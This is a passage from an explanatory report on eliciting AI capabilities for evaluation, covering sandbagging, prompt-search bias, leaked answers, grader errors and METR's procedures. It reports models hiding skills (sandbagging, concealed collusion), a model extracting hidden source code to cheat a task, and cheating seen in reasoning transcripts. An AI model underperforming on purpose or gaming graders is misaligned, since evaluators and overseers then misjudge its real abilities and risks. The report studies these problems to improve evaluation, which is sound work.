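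Most failures that evaluators see probably have simpler causes than password-locking. When models failed because the prompt left no room to reason or the grader missed the answer, a better prompt or grader usually fixed the problem, and none of these models had training that made them resist. Password-locked models therefore overstate how hard it is to elicit an ability after an ordinary failure, though they may understate how hard it is when a capable model sandbags on its own initiative.

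### Bounding what users can extract and what a model might do

Whether failed tests are enough evidence that an ability is absent depends on what the evaluator wants to rule out. Redwood Research distinguishes two aims. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most people could get out of a model by prompting it, training it or building tools around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most the model itself might do if something in real use brought out behavior that the test did not.

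For the first aim, the evaluator compares the testers with the likely attacker. Suppose the evaluator is worried that a lone attacker will use a model to build a weapon. If 100 skilled contractors work on the model full time with better access than the attacker will have, and they fail, the attacker will probably fail too. The contractors only have to be better than the attacker at searching for prompts, even if they miss the best possible one. Sandbagging is also less of a problem, since a model that underperforms for the contractors may well underperform for the attacker, although it could still behave differently with each.

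The comparison holds only for a fixed period and set of users. No team can represent everyone who will ever work on a published model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the test as methods improve and restrict the model if the results change. After publishing the weights, it can still repeat the test but can't withdraw the model.

A stronger team isn't enough for the second aim, because the model may behave differently in deployment even if no one tries to make it. The evaluator has to build a version of the model that behaves at least as dangerously as the real one might, usually by training it to perform the dangerous task as well as it can. This works only if the training covers whatever the model might be hiding.

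Redwood Research illustrates the problem with ten dangerous tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing. The model does badly on one of the test tasks, colluding with another AI system. If it sandbags on all ten tasks, training on the first five will probably stop it from sandbagging on the rest. But if it sandbags only on collusion, which would be an especially useful skill to conceal, that training won't help, and the low score is weak evidence that the model can't collude. Adding collusion to the training tasks would help, but it might also teach the model to collude. The evaluator would then have to judge from the amount of training whether the model already had the skill.

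## How elicitation can overstate or distort a score

An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the highest score is partly reporting luck. Searching for a better prompt can also raise a score for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as a solved example that contains a test answer or an agent that tricks the grader.

### The best of twenty prompts

Suppose a model would get 60% of all possible questions of some kind right, whichever of 20 prompts it receives. An evaluator tests each prompt on 200 questions. The standard error of one prompt's score is

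√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

Each score is right on average, but the highest of the 20 tends to be too high. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the largest of the 20 errors is on average about 1.87 standard errors above zero. The highest-scoring prompt therefore scores about 6.5 points too high on average, and the evaluator reports about 66.5% even though all the prompts work equally well.

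Usually every prompt gets the same 200 questions, so the errors are correlated. If the questions happen to be easy, all 20 scores are too high, whichever prompt the evaluator picks. That shared error averages out to zero over many possible sets of questions. Picking the winner favors only the luck peculiar to each prompt. If the errors have correlation ρ, the average excess is

excess = κ × σ × √(1 − ρ)

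where σ is the standard error of one score and κ is the average maximum of that many independent draws from a standard bell curve (1.87 for 20 draws). With a correlation of 0.75, the square root is 0.5 and the excess falls to about 3.2 points.

| Equally good prompts tried | 200 questions, independent errors | 200 questions, correlation 0.75 | 2,000 questions, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
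| 5 | 4.0 points | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 6.5 points | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 8.7 points | 4.3 | 1.4 |

In practice, prompts differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for how much. On average, the real share of the winner's measured lead over the average prompt is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the spread of the prompts' true accuracies and e is the part of the standard error that is specific to each prompt. In the example with correlated errors, e is 1.7 points. If s is also 1.7 points, the top scorer among 20 prompts appears to beat the average prompt by 4.6 points but really beats it by 2.3.

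Hu and Tang also measured the effect in GEPA, the optimizer that rewrites prompts based on failures. They gave it 16 validation questions, let it run the program 1,000 times, and scored the prompt it returned on 600 questions GEPA had never used. The model tested was Qwen3.5-4B.

| Task | Gain on the 16 validation questions | Gain on 600 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
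| Banking77 (sorting bank customers' requests) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation questions, the validation and real gains differed by at most 3 points. When the team restarted GEPA from its own best prompts with 16 questions, validation scores rose by 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively. These results show that the scores in an optimizer's progress log can overstate real gains, but they don't undermine the gains in the original GEPA paper, which used separate test sets.

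Larger validation sets made the reported gains more accurate, but they didn't reliably produce better prompts. Increasing the set from 16 to 256 questions raised MIPROv2's real gain on TREC from 5.8 points to 11.4 but hardly changed GEPA's. With a fixed number of runs, GEPA can try fewer prompts when the validation set is larger.

The bias is much smaller when the evaluation set is large. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro. On average, the winning prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. But that reference is close to a plain average of the scores of all the prompts the search kept, because a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 30%. So much of the difference may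 be a real advantage of the best prompt over the average one.

The same tables contain a cleaner comparison, in which the researchers picked the prompt on one half of the questions and scored it on the other. The winner's score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the score from this split. For the model Yi-1.5, one search found a prompt that scored 21.4% on maths, compared with 19.6% for the default. Picking and scoring on separate halves still gave 21.1%, so that prompt probably was better than the default, although the reference value of 19.3% made it look worse.

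Picking the top entry on a leaderboard tends to overstate its score, just as picking the best prompt does. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the excess by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, where 173 entries had attempted 500 programming tasks, the two leaders were tied at 79.2%, and about 0.9 points of that was luck. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess for the leader ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

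### What a separate test set fixes

A prompt's luck on the development questions doesn't carry over to new ones. In the example, the prompt that scored 66.5% would average 60% on 200 new questions. The new score still has a standard error of 3.5 points, but it is now about as likely to be too low as too high.

Hu and Tang removed the average bias from the reported gain by comparing the starting prompt with the current one on only 64 unused questions. The typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points. They estimate that an evaluator needs a few hundred questions to do that.

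Scoring prompts on a separate set can also show that an apparent loss isn't real. In 12 optimizer runs on a multilingual toxicity benchmark, the best discarded prompt seemed to score 2.1 points higher than the prompt the optimizer returned. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) reports that this advantage disappeared (−0.1 points) when the researchers picked the best prompt on half of the test and scored it on the other half.

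A held-out test set gives less protection each time the evaluator goes back to it. Suppose she tunes ten prompts, checking each one's test score before tuning the next, and reports the highest score. If the prompts are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, that score is about 2.7 points too high. By choosing a prompt this way, she uses the test set as a second development set. Hiding the questions doesn't prevent this, because she still learns a little about them from each score.

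Reusing test sets has done less harm than this reasoning might suggest. When researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks, accuracy generally fell, but models that did better on the old tests also did better on the new ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that similar models make similar mistakes, which limits the harm from reuse. For the same reason, correlated errors reduce the excess for the best of 20 prompts.

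Another explanation is that developers mostly react to clear new records, so a leaderboard reveals little about its hidden questions. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports results on several tasks, because an entry can then be the best in many different ways. They attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then used the feedback to select rules that seemed to do well and combined those by majority vote.

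When the attackers saw only new records in the total score, the combined rule ranked first on the reused questions but not on new ones in 48.5% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. This false first place occurred in 95.2% of trials when they could see the task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on all tasks. The attacks took 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, far more than a person would make by hand, though an automatic search could make that many. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

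The safest remedy is to use a fresh test set for each important comparison. When new questions are expensive, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes an alternative called Thresholdout. Software keeps the test set hidden and reveals a noisy version of the test result only when that result differs clearly from the result on the development data.

### Scaffolds fitted to one benchmark

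If the development and test questions come from the same benchmark, testing on separate questions can't show whether a prompt or scaffold works only on that benchmark. The clearest examples come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that a model must figure out without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, publishes some of the games and keeps the rest hidden.

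The foundation released a scaffold that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a score on those games can mean. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also describes scaffolds built by hired researchers with access to only three games. One of these scaffolds raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another game Opus scored 0.0% with and without it.

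The foundation concludes that such scaffolds don't carry over from games their builders have seen to new ones. Its example doesn't quite show this, because neither game was among the three the builders had, and the scaffold carried over very well to one and not at all to the other. An evaluator who happened to test only the first game would have greatly overestimated what the scaffold adds in general.

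The same problem occurs when models write their own scaffolds. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), which also used ARC-AGI-3, found that gains on the development games sometimes came with losses on held-out ones. Of 18 final scaffolds that were cheaper to run, only five gained more than five points on the held-out games.

### Leaked and memorized answers

A few-shot prompt can give away test answers if its solved examples overlap with the test. This happened on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares AI agents on several benchmarks. For TAU-bench, which tests customer service with simulated customers, the HAL team used an agent from the benchmark's own code repository that loads solved examples from a file. An automated analysis of the logs revealed that the examples leaked test data, which would not have been clear from the final accuracy scores alone. *Holistic Agent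 Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the team excluded every result from that agent.

Hints can leak answers more gradually. GEPA copies facts from practice questions into its prompts, which is legitimate if those facts would help on any question of that kind. But if a practice question reappears in the test, the prompt may already contain its answer.

A model can also memorize test questions during training, usually because someone posted them online. Splitting the benchmark into development and test sets doesn't help if the training data contained both. Memorization can raise the default score as well as the elicited one, so its effect on the elicitation gap is hard to predict. A prompt that closely matches the published wording might lead the model to repeat a memorized answer when a paraphrase would not.

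Outsiders can rarely check for memorization directly, because most developers don't publish their training data. Unpublished benchmark tasks can also be at risk, since testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to its developer's servers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges this risk for its 120 "semi-private" tasks, though exposure doesn't prove that any developer trained on them. Questions written after a model's training ended are a better safeguard than a split of an old benchmark.

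### Errors in the grading

Agents can raise their scores by exploiting the grader. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer to one task. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

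| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure may be too strict, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR also believes the wording of the prompt and task affects how often a model cheats. A prompt that presses an agent to get the highest score could therefore bring out more cheating rather than more skill, so evaluators should read the transcripts of the best runs before crediting the prompt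 for them.

Some graders give credit to agents that do nothing. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an agent that takes no action passes 5 of the 115 tasks in TAU-bench's retail section, a score of 4.3%, because the correct outcome of those tasks requires no output and no change to the database.

Grading errors can also make scores too low. HAL's general-purpose scaffold often ended TAU-bench conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that the benchmark graded only about half of the scaffold's conversations and recorded the rest as failures. Anyone who compared this scaffold with one written for the benchmark would have mistaken part of the effect of this software fault for a gain from better elicitation.

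When another model grades the answers, a prompt can raise the score by exploiting the judge's biases. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A prompt that only makes answers longer then raises a model's win rate against its own earlier answers from 50% to 60%. This is why the length adjustments in the studies of expert roles matter. A judge that favors confident answers and doesn't check facts would also reward the invented experience in Gwern's simulated forum comments.

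The problem is worse if the search uses the same judge as the final test. The gain from quality markers in *Treasure Hunt* has a similar weakness because the same judge assigned the markers in training. Evaluators can check such a gain by using a different judge or human graders, or by comparing answers of similar length.

### Tuning one model and not its rival

A developer has good reason to find the best prompt for its own model and little reason to do the same for a competitor's. If model A gets its best prompt and model B only the default, the reported lead is

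E(A) − S(B, P₀) = [E(A) − E(B)] + gap(B)

so A's lead is too large by the whole of B's elicitation gap. In the invented example from the start, Alder's developer could report a win of 78% to 64%, although Birch is 2 points better when both models get their best prompts.

Weak baselines are common in research too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) re-examined seven papers that claimed reinforcement learning had improved models' reasoning. They did not find the claimed improvements, because the papers had reported scores for the original models that were well below previously published ones. If the original model is tested with a poor prompt or a faulty grader, almost any further training will appear to help.

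A developer can also give its model an advantage by allowing it more attempts at each question. In February 2025, xAI announced that Grok 3 had scored 93.3 on that year's AIME maths competition. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025), that score came from a vote over 64 attempts per question. With one attempt, Grok 3 scored 77.3. An OpenAI employee objected to the comparison with o3-mini, whose score of 86.6 was between Grok 3's two scores.

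On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, a few large companies could privately test several versions of a model and submit only the score of the one they preferred. This gave them more chances at a lucky high score than competitors who submitted one version. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) names Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. In its simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that means winning about 64% of the time on the usual scale for such ratings.

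A recent dispute concerns ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 held the record with 30.2%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed its model's low score on the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the conversation grew long. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarizes old messages instead of deleting them.

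| Model and settings | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official scaffold | Hidden | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official scaffold | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning kept and compaction on | Public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, high reasoning effort | Hidden | 30.2% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the hidden ones, the verified result in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize considers the public games materially easier. With the official scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the hidden ones. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's settings, its score on the hidden games would be about 22%, below Opus 5's. This estimate is rough, but it shows that we can't tell from the published scores which model was better.

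OpenAI's evidence that the official scaffold held its model back is much stronger, because OpenAI changed the settings and kept the model and games the same. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general-purpose settings available to every customer were fair, while scaffolds made for the benchmark were not. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

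ARC Prize now describes two test conditions. The Standard condition gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. The Provider Adapter condition uses the memory features that each company designed for its model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at maximum reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% under the Standard condition and 98.6% with the adapter. At low effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The foundation says it will report and label both conditions, because the Standard score allows models to be compared under equal conditions and the adapter score is closer to what customers can get.

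### When publishing a method is itself a risk

A method that raises a model's score on a dangerous task could also help an attacker. Publishing general techniques, such as giving the model solved examples and room to reason, adds little risk because they are already widely known. But a particular prompt that gets a model to plan an attack, or a small dataset that restores a suppressed skill, could save an attacker weeks of work.

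A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can block a prompt before the evaluator publishes it, but a method that works on published weights stays useful for as long as people run their copies. Modified models are also a hazard, but an outside evaluator can test one through the developer's servers without holding a copy. OpenAI gave METR this kind of access to a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

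Evaluators of dangerous abilities generally publish the overall result and the kinds of method they used, but share the sensitive prompts, transcripts and training data only with the developer and sometimes government bodies. They can also demonstrate a method on a harmless task, as Greenblatt and colleagues did when they hid and then recovered a model's skills in maths and programming. Other researchers can then check that the method works without learning how to apply it to a weapon.

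When evaluators withhold details, outsiders can't repeat the test or judge how good the search was. They also can't always tell why the details are missing. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. They informally understood that OpenAI's review was to check for confidential information, not to approve its conclusions about safety or risk, and METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

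## How much elicitation effort is enough, and how to report it

Elicitation takes staff time, model calls and sometimes further training, and an evaluator can always try one more prompt. To decide when to stop, she needs to know how much the score usually rises with extra effort and what decision depends on it.

### What extra effort has added

In 2024, METR measured how much different kinds of effort added to the abilities of GPT-4 agents. It used 195 tasks in 12 families, such as repairing a misconfigured server, cloning a simple web game and answering science questions using a browser. The first agent ran on the base model, with a demonstration of agent behavior in its prompt. The next agents used versions that OpenAI had post-trained, in the same simple scaffold. METR then kept the model fixed and improved the scaffold with a different prompt format and better tools for browsing, editing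 files and reasoning. Finally, it added a reward model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step.

| Agent | Tasks solved (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training, simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| Same post-trained model, METR's best scaffold and action selection | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own work added 8 points, but this gain was not statistically significant, and the intervals are wide enough that the true gain could be close to zero or well above 10 points. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to dramatically improve a model whose developer has already trained it competently to act as an agent.

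Both gains have known biases. METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt, so 5% is probably too low and the gain from post-training too high. The 8-point gain may be too low, because METR could train the model only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and left out obvious techniques, such as training on human demonstrations. Extra effort can also lower performance. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model.

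GPT-4 is outdated, but a newer comparison gave a similar result. Some readers of METR's time-horizon estimates suspected that its general-purpose scaffolds limited models' performance, since Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) tested this in February with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts and looks at the result, and Codex with Triframe, in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them.

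To see whether the differences could be due to chance, METR repeatedly resampled its data and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what we would expect if the two performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have done worse, but the difference was not significant.

Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off at the original budget of 8 million tokens, so METR also reran it with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

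The transcripts suggest that the commercial scaffolds had no advantage because they were designed for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, although no user was there to reply. METR thinks small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, might improve the results moderately.

Epoch AI's results seem to conflict with this. It found that switching scaffolds can change a SWE-bench Verified score by 11 to 15 points, and concluded that the scaffold matters as much as the model's raw capabilities. But those figures are the largest differences among several scaffolds, while METR compared pairs of scaffolds that both worked well. Both results could be true if a poor scaffold lowers scores a lot and polishing a decent one raises them only a little. The tasks also differed, so this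 is only a likely explanation.

Even experienced evaluators can substantially underestimate what a model can do. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits on February 12, 2026, and scores rose significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It made all three changes at once, so it's unclear which of them raised the scores.

Larger token budgets may help more in other fields. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers evaluators to research by the UK AI Security Institute on cyber tasks, where success rates were higher with larger budgets. A budget that is ample for ordinary programming may therefore be too small for hacking. Evaluators can check this by plotting the score against the number of tokens used. METR did this in 2024 and found that its agents' performance had levelled off by its limit of 500,000 tokens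 per task. It had set that limit to at least ten times what an efficient solution should need.

### Gains measured in training compute

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, so some researchers convert them into equivalent increases in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The AI Security Institute states that elicitation can improve performance as much as increasing training compute "between five and twenty times". This range almost certainly comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), a review of ways to improve models after training, which gives the same numbers.

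Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches score p* with the help of some technique. If a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach the same score, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If a hypothetical benchmark score rises by 4 points with each doubling of training compute, a prompt that adds 10 points is worth 10/4 = 2.5 doublings, or a compute-equivalent gain of 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7 times. If the score rises by only 2 points per doubling, the same 10 points are worth five doublings, or 32 times the compute. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that the technique is powerful or that more training does little to raise the score on that benchmark.

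Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published results rather than new experiments. They mostly looked for cases in which a model with a technique beat a larger model without it, which gives a minimum for the technique's gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain from tool use was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in compute.

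| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tasks, less on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Agent that searches over possible actions | over 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
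| Training to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues found that most techniques gave gains of more than a factor of 5 and some more than 20, which the institute's wording misstates as a range. Training a model to follow instructions gave a gain of over 3,900 times on instruction-following tests but none on many other language benchmarks. The list also includes training methods and data cleaning, so the institute's statement is not an estimate of what prompts alone can do.

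The figures are also from 2023 or earlier. Chain-of-thought prompting helped as much as a ninefold increase in training compute for models that didn't reason unless asked, but it probably helps models that reason by default much less. More training compute also tends to improve a model at almost everything, while these techniques often help with only one kind of task.

SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organization, tried to extend the estimates into a trend over time so that assessors could predict how much a model would improve after being published or stolen. It concluded that the data were insufficient. One major uncertainty is how well the techniques combine. If one gives a 5-fold gain and another a 10-fold gain, using both might give a 50-fold gain, or little more than 10-fold if they fix the same weakness.

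### METR's procedure

If nobody can precisely forecast the effect of later improvements, evaluators need a way to tell which failures a little more work would fix. METR proposed one in guidelines from the GPT-4 era. The model first gets basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best available scaffold. The evaluator then runs it on the development set, reads the failures and sorts them into three kinds.

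A spurious failure has little to do with ability and has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. A real failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn the missing skill. A tradeoff has an easy fix for the current task, but that fix could cause problems on other tasks. The table applies these categories to an agent that must find and repair a security flaw in a web server.

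| What went wrong | Category | Why | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finds the flaw, then waits for a user to approve the repair | Spurious | There is no user, and one line in the prompt could explain that | Fixes it, even if it first appears in the final test |
| The agent misunderstands how the server's encryption works | Real | No general instruction supplies the missing knowledge | Tries to improve it on the development set, then counts any remaining failures |
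| The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Tradeoff | Less checking would help here but cause mistakes elsewhere | Either repairs it like a spurious failure, or looks for a general fix on the development set and counts what remains |

METR also gives a rule for when to stop elicitation and run the test set. The evaluator must first fix or work around every spurious failure on the development set. She must then either address all the major kinds of failure, or address the five most important and find that new kinds keep appearing in their place.

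Evaluators normally don't correct failures on the test set, but METR lets them fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, continue from the point of failure, or count the run as a success. Suppose an agent passes 20 of 50 test tasks, and 8 of its 30 failures are spurious, 6 are tradeoffs and 16 are real. Its score is 40% without corrections, 56% if the spurious failures count as successes, and 68% if the tradeoffs do too. Counting a run as a success is generous, because an agent that stopped to ask for approval might have failed the task anyway. This is cautious in a test for dangerous abilities, but would be unfair in a comparison of products.

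Next, the evaluator looks for warning signs, including:

- a low success rate on easy tasks, which suggests poor elicitation
- some success on very hard tasks, which may mean that a lucky guess is enough
- widely varying scores on repeated runs of one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10
- a much higher score on the development set than on the test set, which suggests overfitting
- a lower total after the evaluator excludes or repeats some runs, which suggests that someone is gaming the test

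METR recommends testing the whole procedure on a familiar model to see if the result is reasonable, and perhaps on a password-locked model to see if the procedure finds the hidden ability. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to find one.

METR called the guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". When it wrote them, it had not run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are natural groups that behave as expected. The distinction between spurious and real failures matters most, and it can depend on the scaffold. METR listed losing track of earlier information as a real failure, but a scaffold that manages memory better might fix it across many tasks.

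### The safety margin

Even a thorough evaluation measures what people can get out of a model today. METR therefore adds a safety margin for improvements that the developer makes before the next evaluation, or that outsiders make, especially if they steal the weights. If T is the score at which a model becomes dangerous and m is the margin, the model passes only if

E(M) + m < T

The choice of margin can decide whether a model passes. Suppose the danger level is 50% and the elicited score is 38%. Adding a margin of 8 points gives 46%, so the model passes, but adding 15 points gives 53%, so it fails.

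METR ran its 2024 experiment partly to find out how large the margin should be. The results suggest that this depends heavily on the state of the model. A base model can improve by 25 points with ordinary post-training, so a small margin above its score would be inadequate. For a model that already works well as an agent, METR's best estimate was that a modest effort adds 8 points, but a margin should cover plausible gains and not just the most likely one. The tasks were also not especially dangerous, and METR points out that developers have probably put less effort into dangerous skills, which may leave more room for easy gains.

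Davidson and colleagues suggest a similar buffer, with protective measures starting at a capability level below the one considered hazardous. Their reason is that many more organizations can afford to improve a leading model than to train one. They cite an estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million. Adapting a finished model sometimes takes less than 0.01% of the original training compute, which for a $50 million model is under $5,000.

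### Matching the effort to possible misusers

The AI Security Institute keeps a checklist so that its teams run elicitation experiments the same way. Before an experiment, researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis and run a small pilot. They have to keep test data out of tuning and check whether the tuning tasks resemble the test tasks. They record failed methods as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. The checklist also covers writing prompts and building scaffolds, including fixing glaring failures and working through prompting techniques that might help. The institute treats the more intuitive parts as still-developing norms, which a working group maintains.

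To decide how much elicitation to do, the institute considers the skill, knowledge and computing power of the people who might misuse the model. Someone with little knowledge of chemistry may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, so sampling fifty answers won't help them much. A well-funded group with its own chemists can sample fifty, pick the best and run several copies of the model that check one another. An evaluator therefore has to let an expert choose among the answers when estimating what such a group could do, but should not when estimating what the novice could do.

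The number of users also matters because, as METR notes, many people will try many different approaches if a company deploys a model widely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 10,000 curious users has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a dangerous prompt in a given month. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000 ≈ 86%. A team of 20 testers, each ten times as likely as a user to find one, would succeed in a month only about 4% of the time. A test team can therefore miss what the public will find, even if it is better than any single attacker, which is a reason to keep testing and monitoring after release.

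More elicitation is also pointless if it can't change the decision. If the default score is above the danger level, a higher score makes no difference. If the elicited score is 10%, the danger level is 50% and no known method has added more than 20 points on similar tasks, the evaluator can reasonably stop. Extra effort is most useful when the score is just below the level that would trigger new safeguards, which is also when a developer keen to release the model has the strongest motive to stop early.

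### What the EU and developers rely on

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most capable models should test them. According to the International Network, an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Each requirement affects elicitation. A test lacks internal validity if it understates ability because the grader misses correct answers. It lacks external validity if it withholds tools that real users will have. Other evaluators can reproduce an elicited score only if they have the prompts and settings used to produce it.

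The Code also expects evaluators to have appropriate access to the model. Outside evaluators who can only send prompts can't use the training methods that worked best at recovering hidden abilities, so the quality of elicitation depends partly on access.

METR investigated whether its test results for OpenAI's GPT-5 could be misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident in the measured capabilities. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. Written reasoning is useful evidence only as long as models write down what they intend, and experiments on test recognition and sandbagging give reason to doubt that they do.

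Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini models probably can't scheme successfully also depends on good elicitation, since better prompts or tools might have let a model pass the stealth tests.

The main difficulty in evaluating Anthropic's recent models is that the tests have become too easy. In February 2026, the company argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of the company's less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of its tests of autonomous work no longer distinguished between models, and its finding about capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but did not find that the risk was high.

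By June, METR's own tests had the same problem. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but could not use these tasks to set an upper bound on its capabilities. Better elicitation wouldn't have helped, because when a model solves most of the hardest tasks available, only harder tasks can show where its abilities end.

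The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 is an example of what developers now disclose. A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to describe its abilities and risks. This one includes a summary by METR (2026) of a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. METR relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also had ten business days of access to the model, with its reasoning visible, and ran a few tests itself. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

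Ten days is enough time to catch gross errors but probably not to run the kind of search that recovered hidden abilities in experiments. An outside reviewer who relies on the developer's scores also relies on the developer's elicitation. Having 212 scores doesn't solve this problem if the same weakness, such as too low a token limit, affects many of them.

### Safety arguments that rest on limited capability

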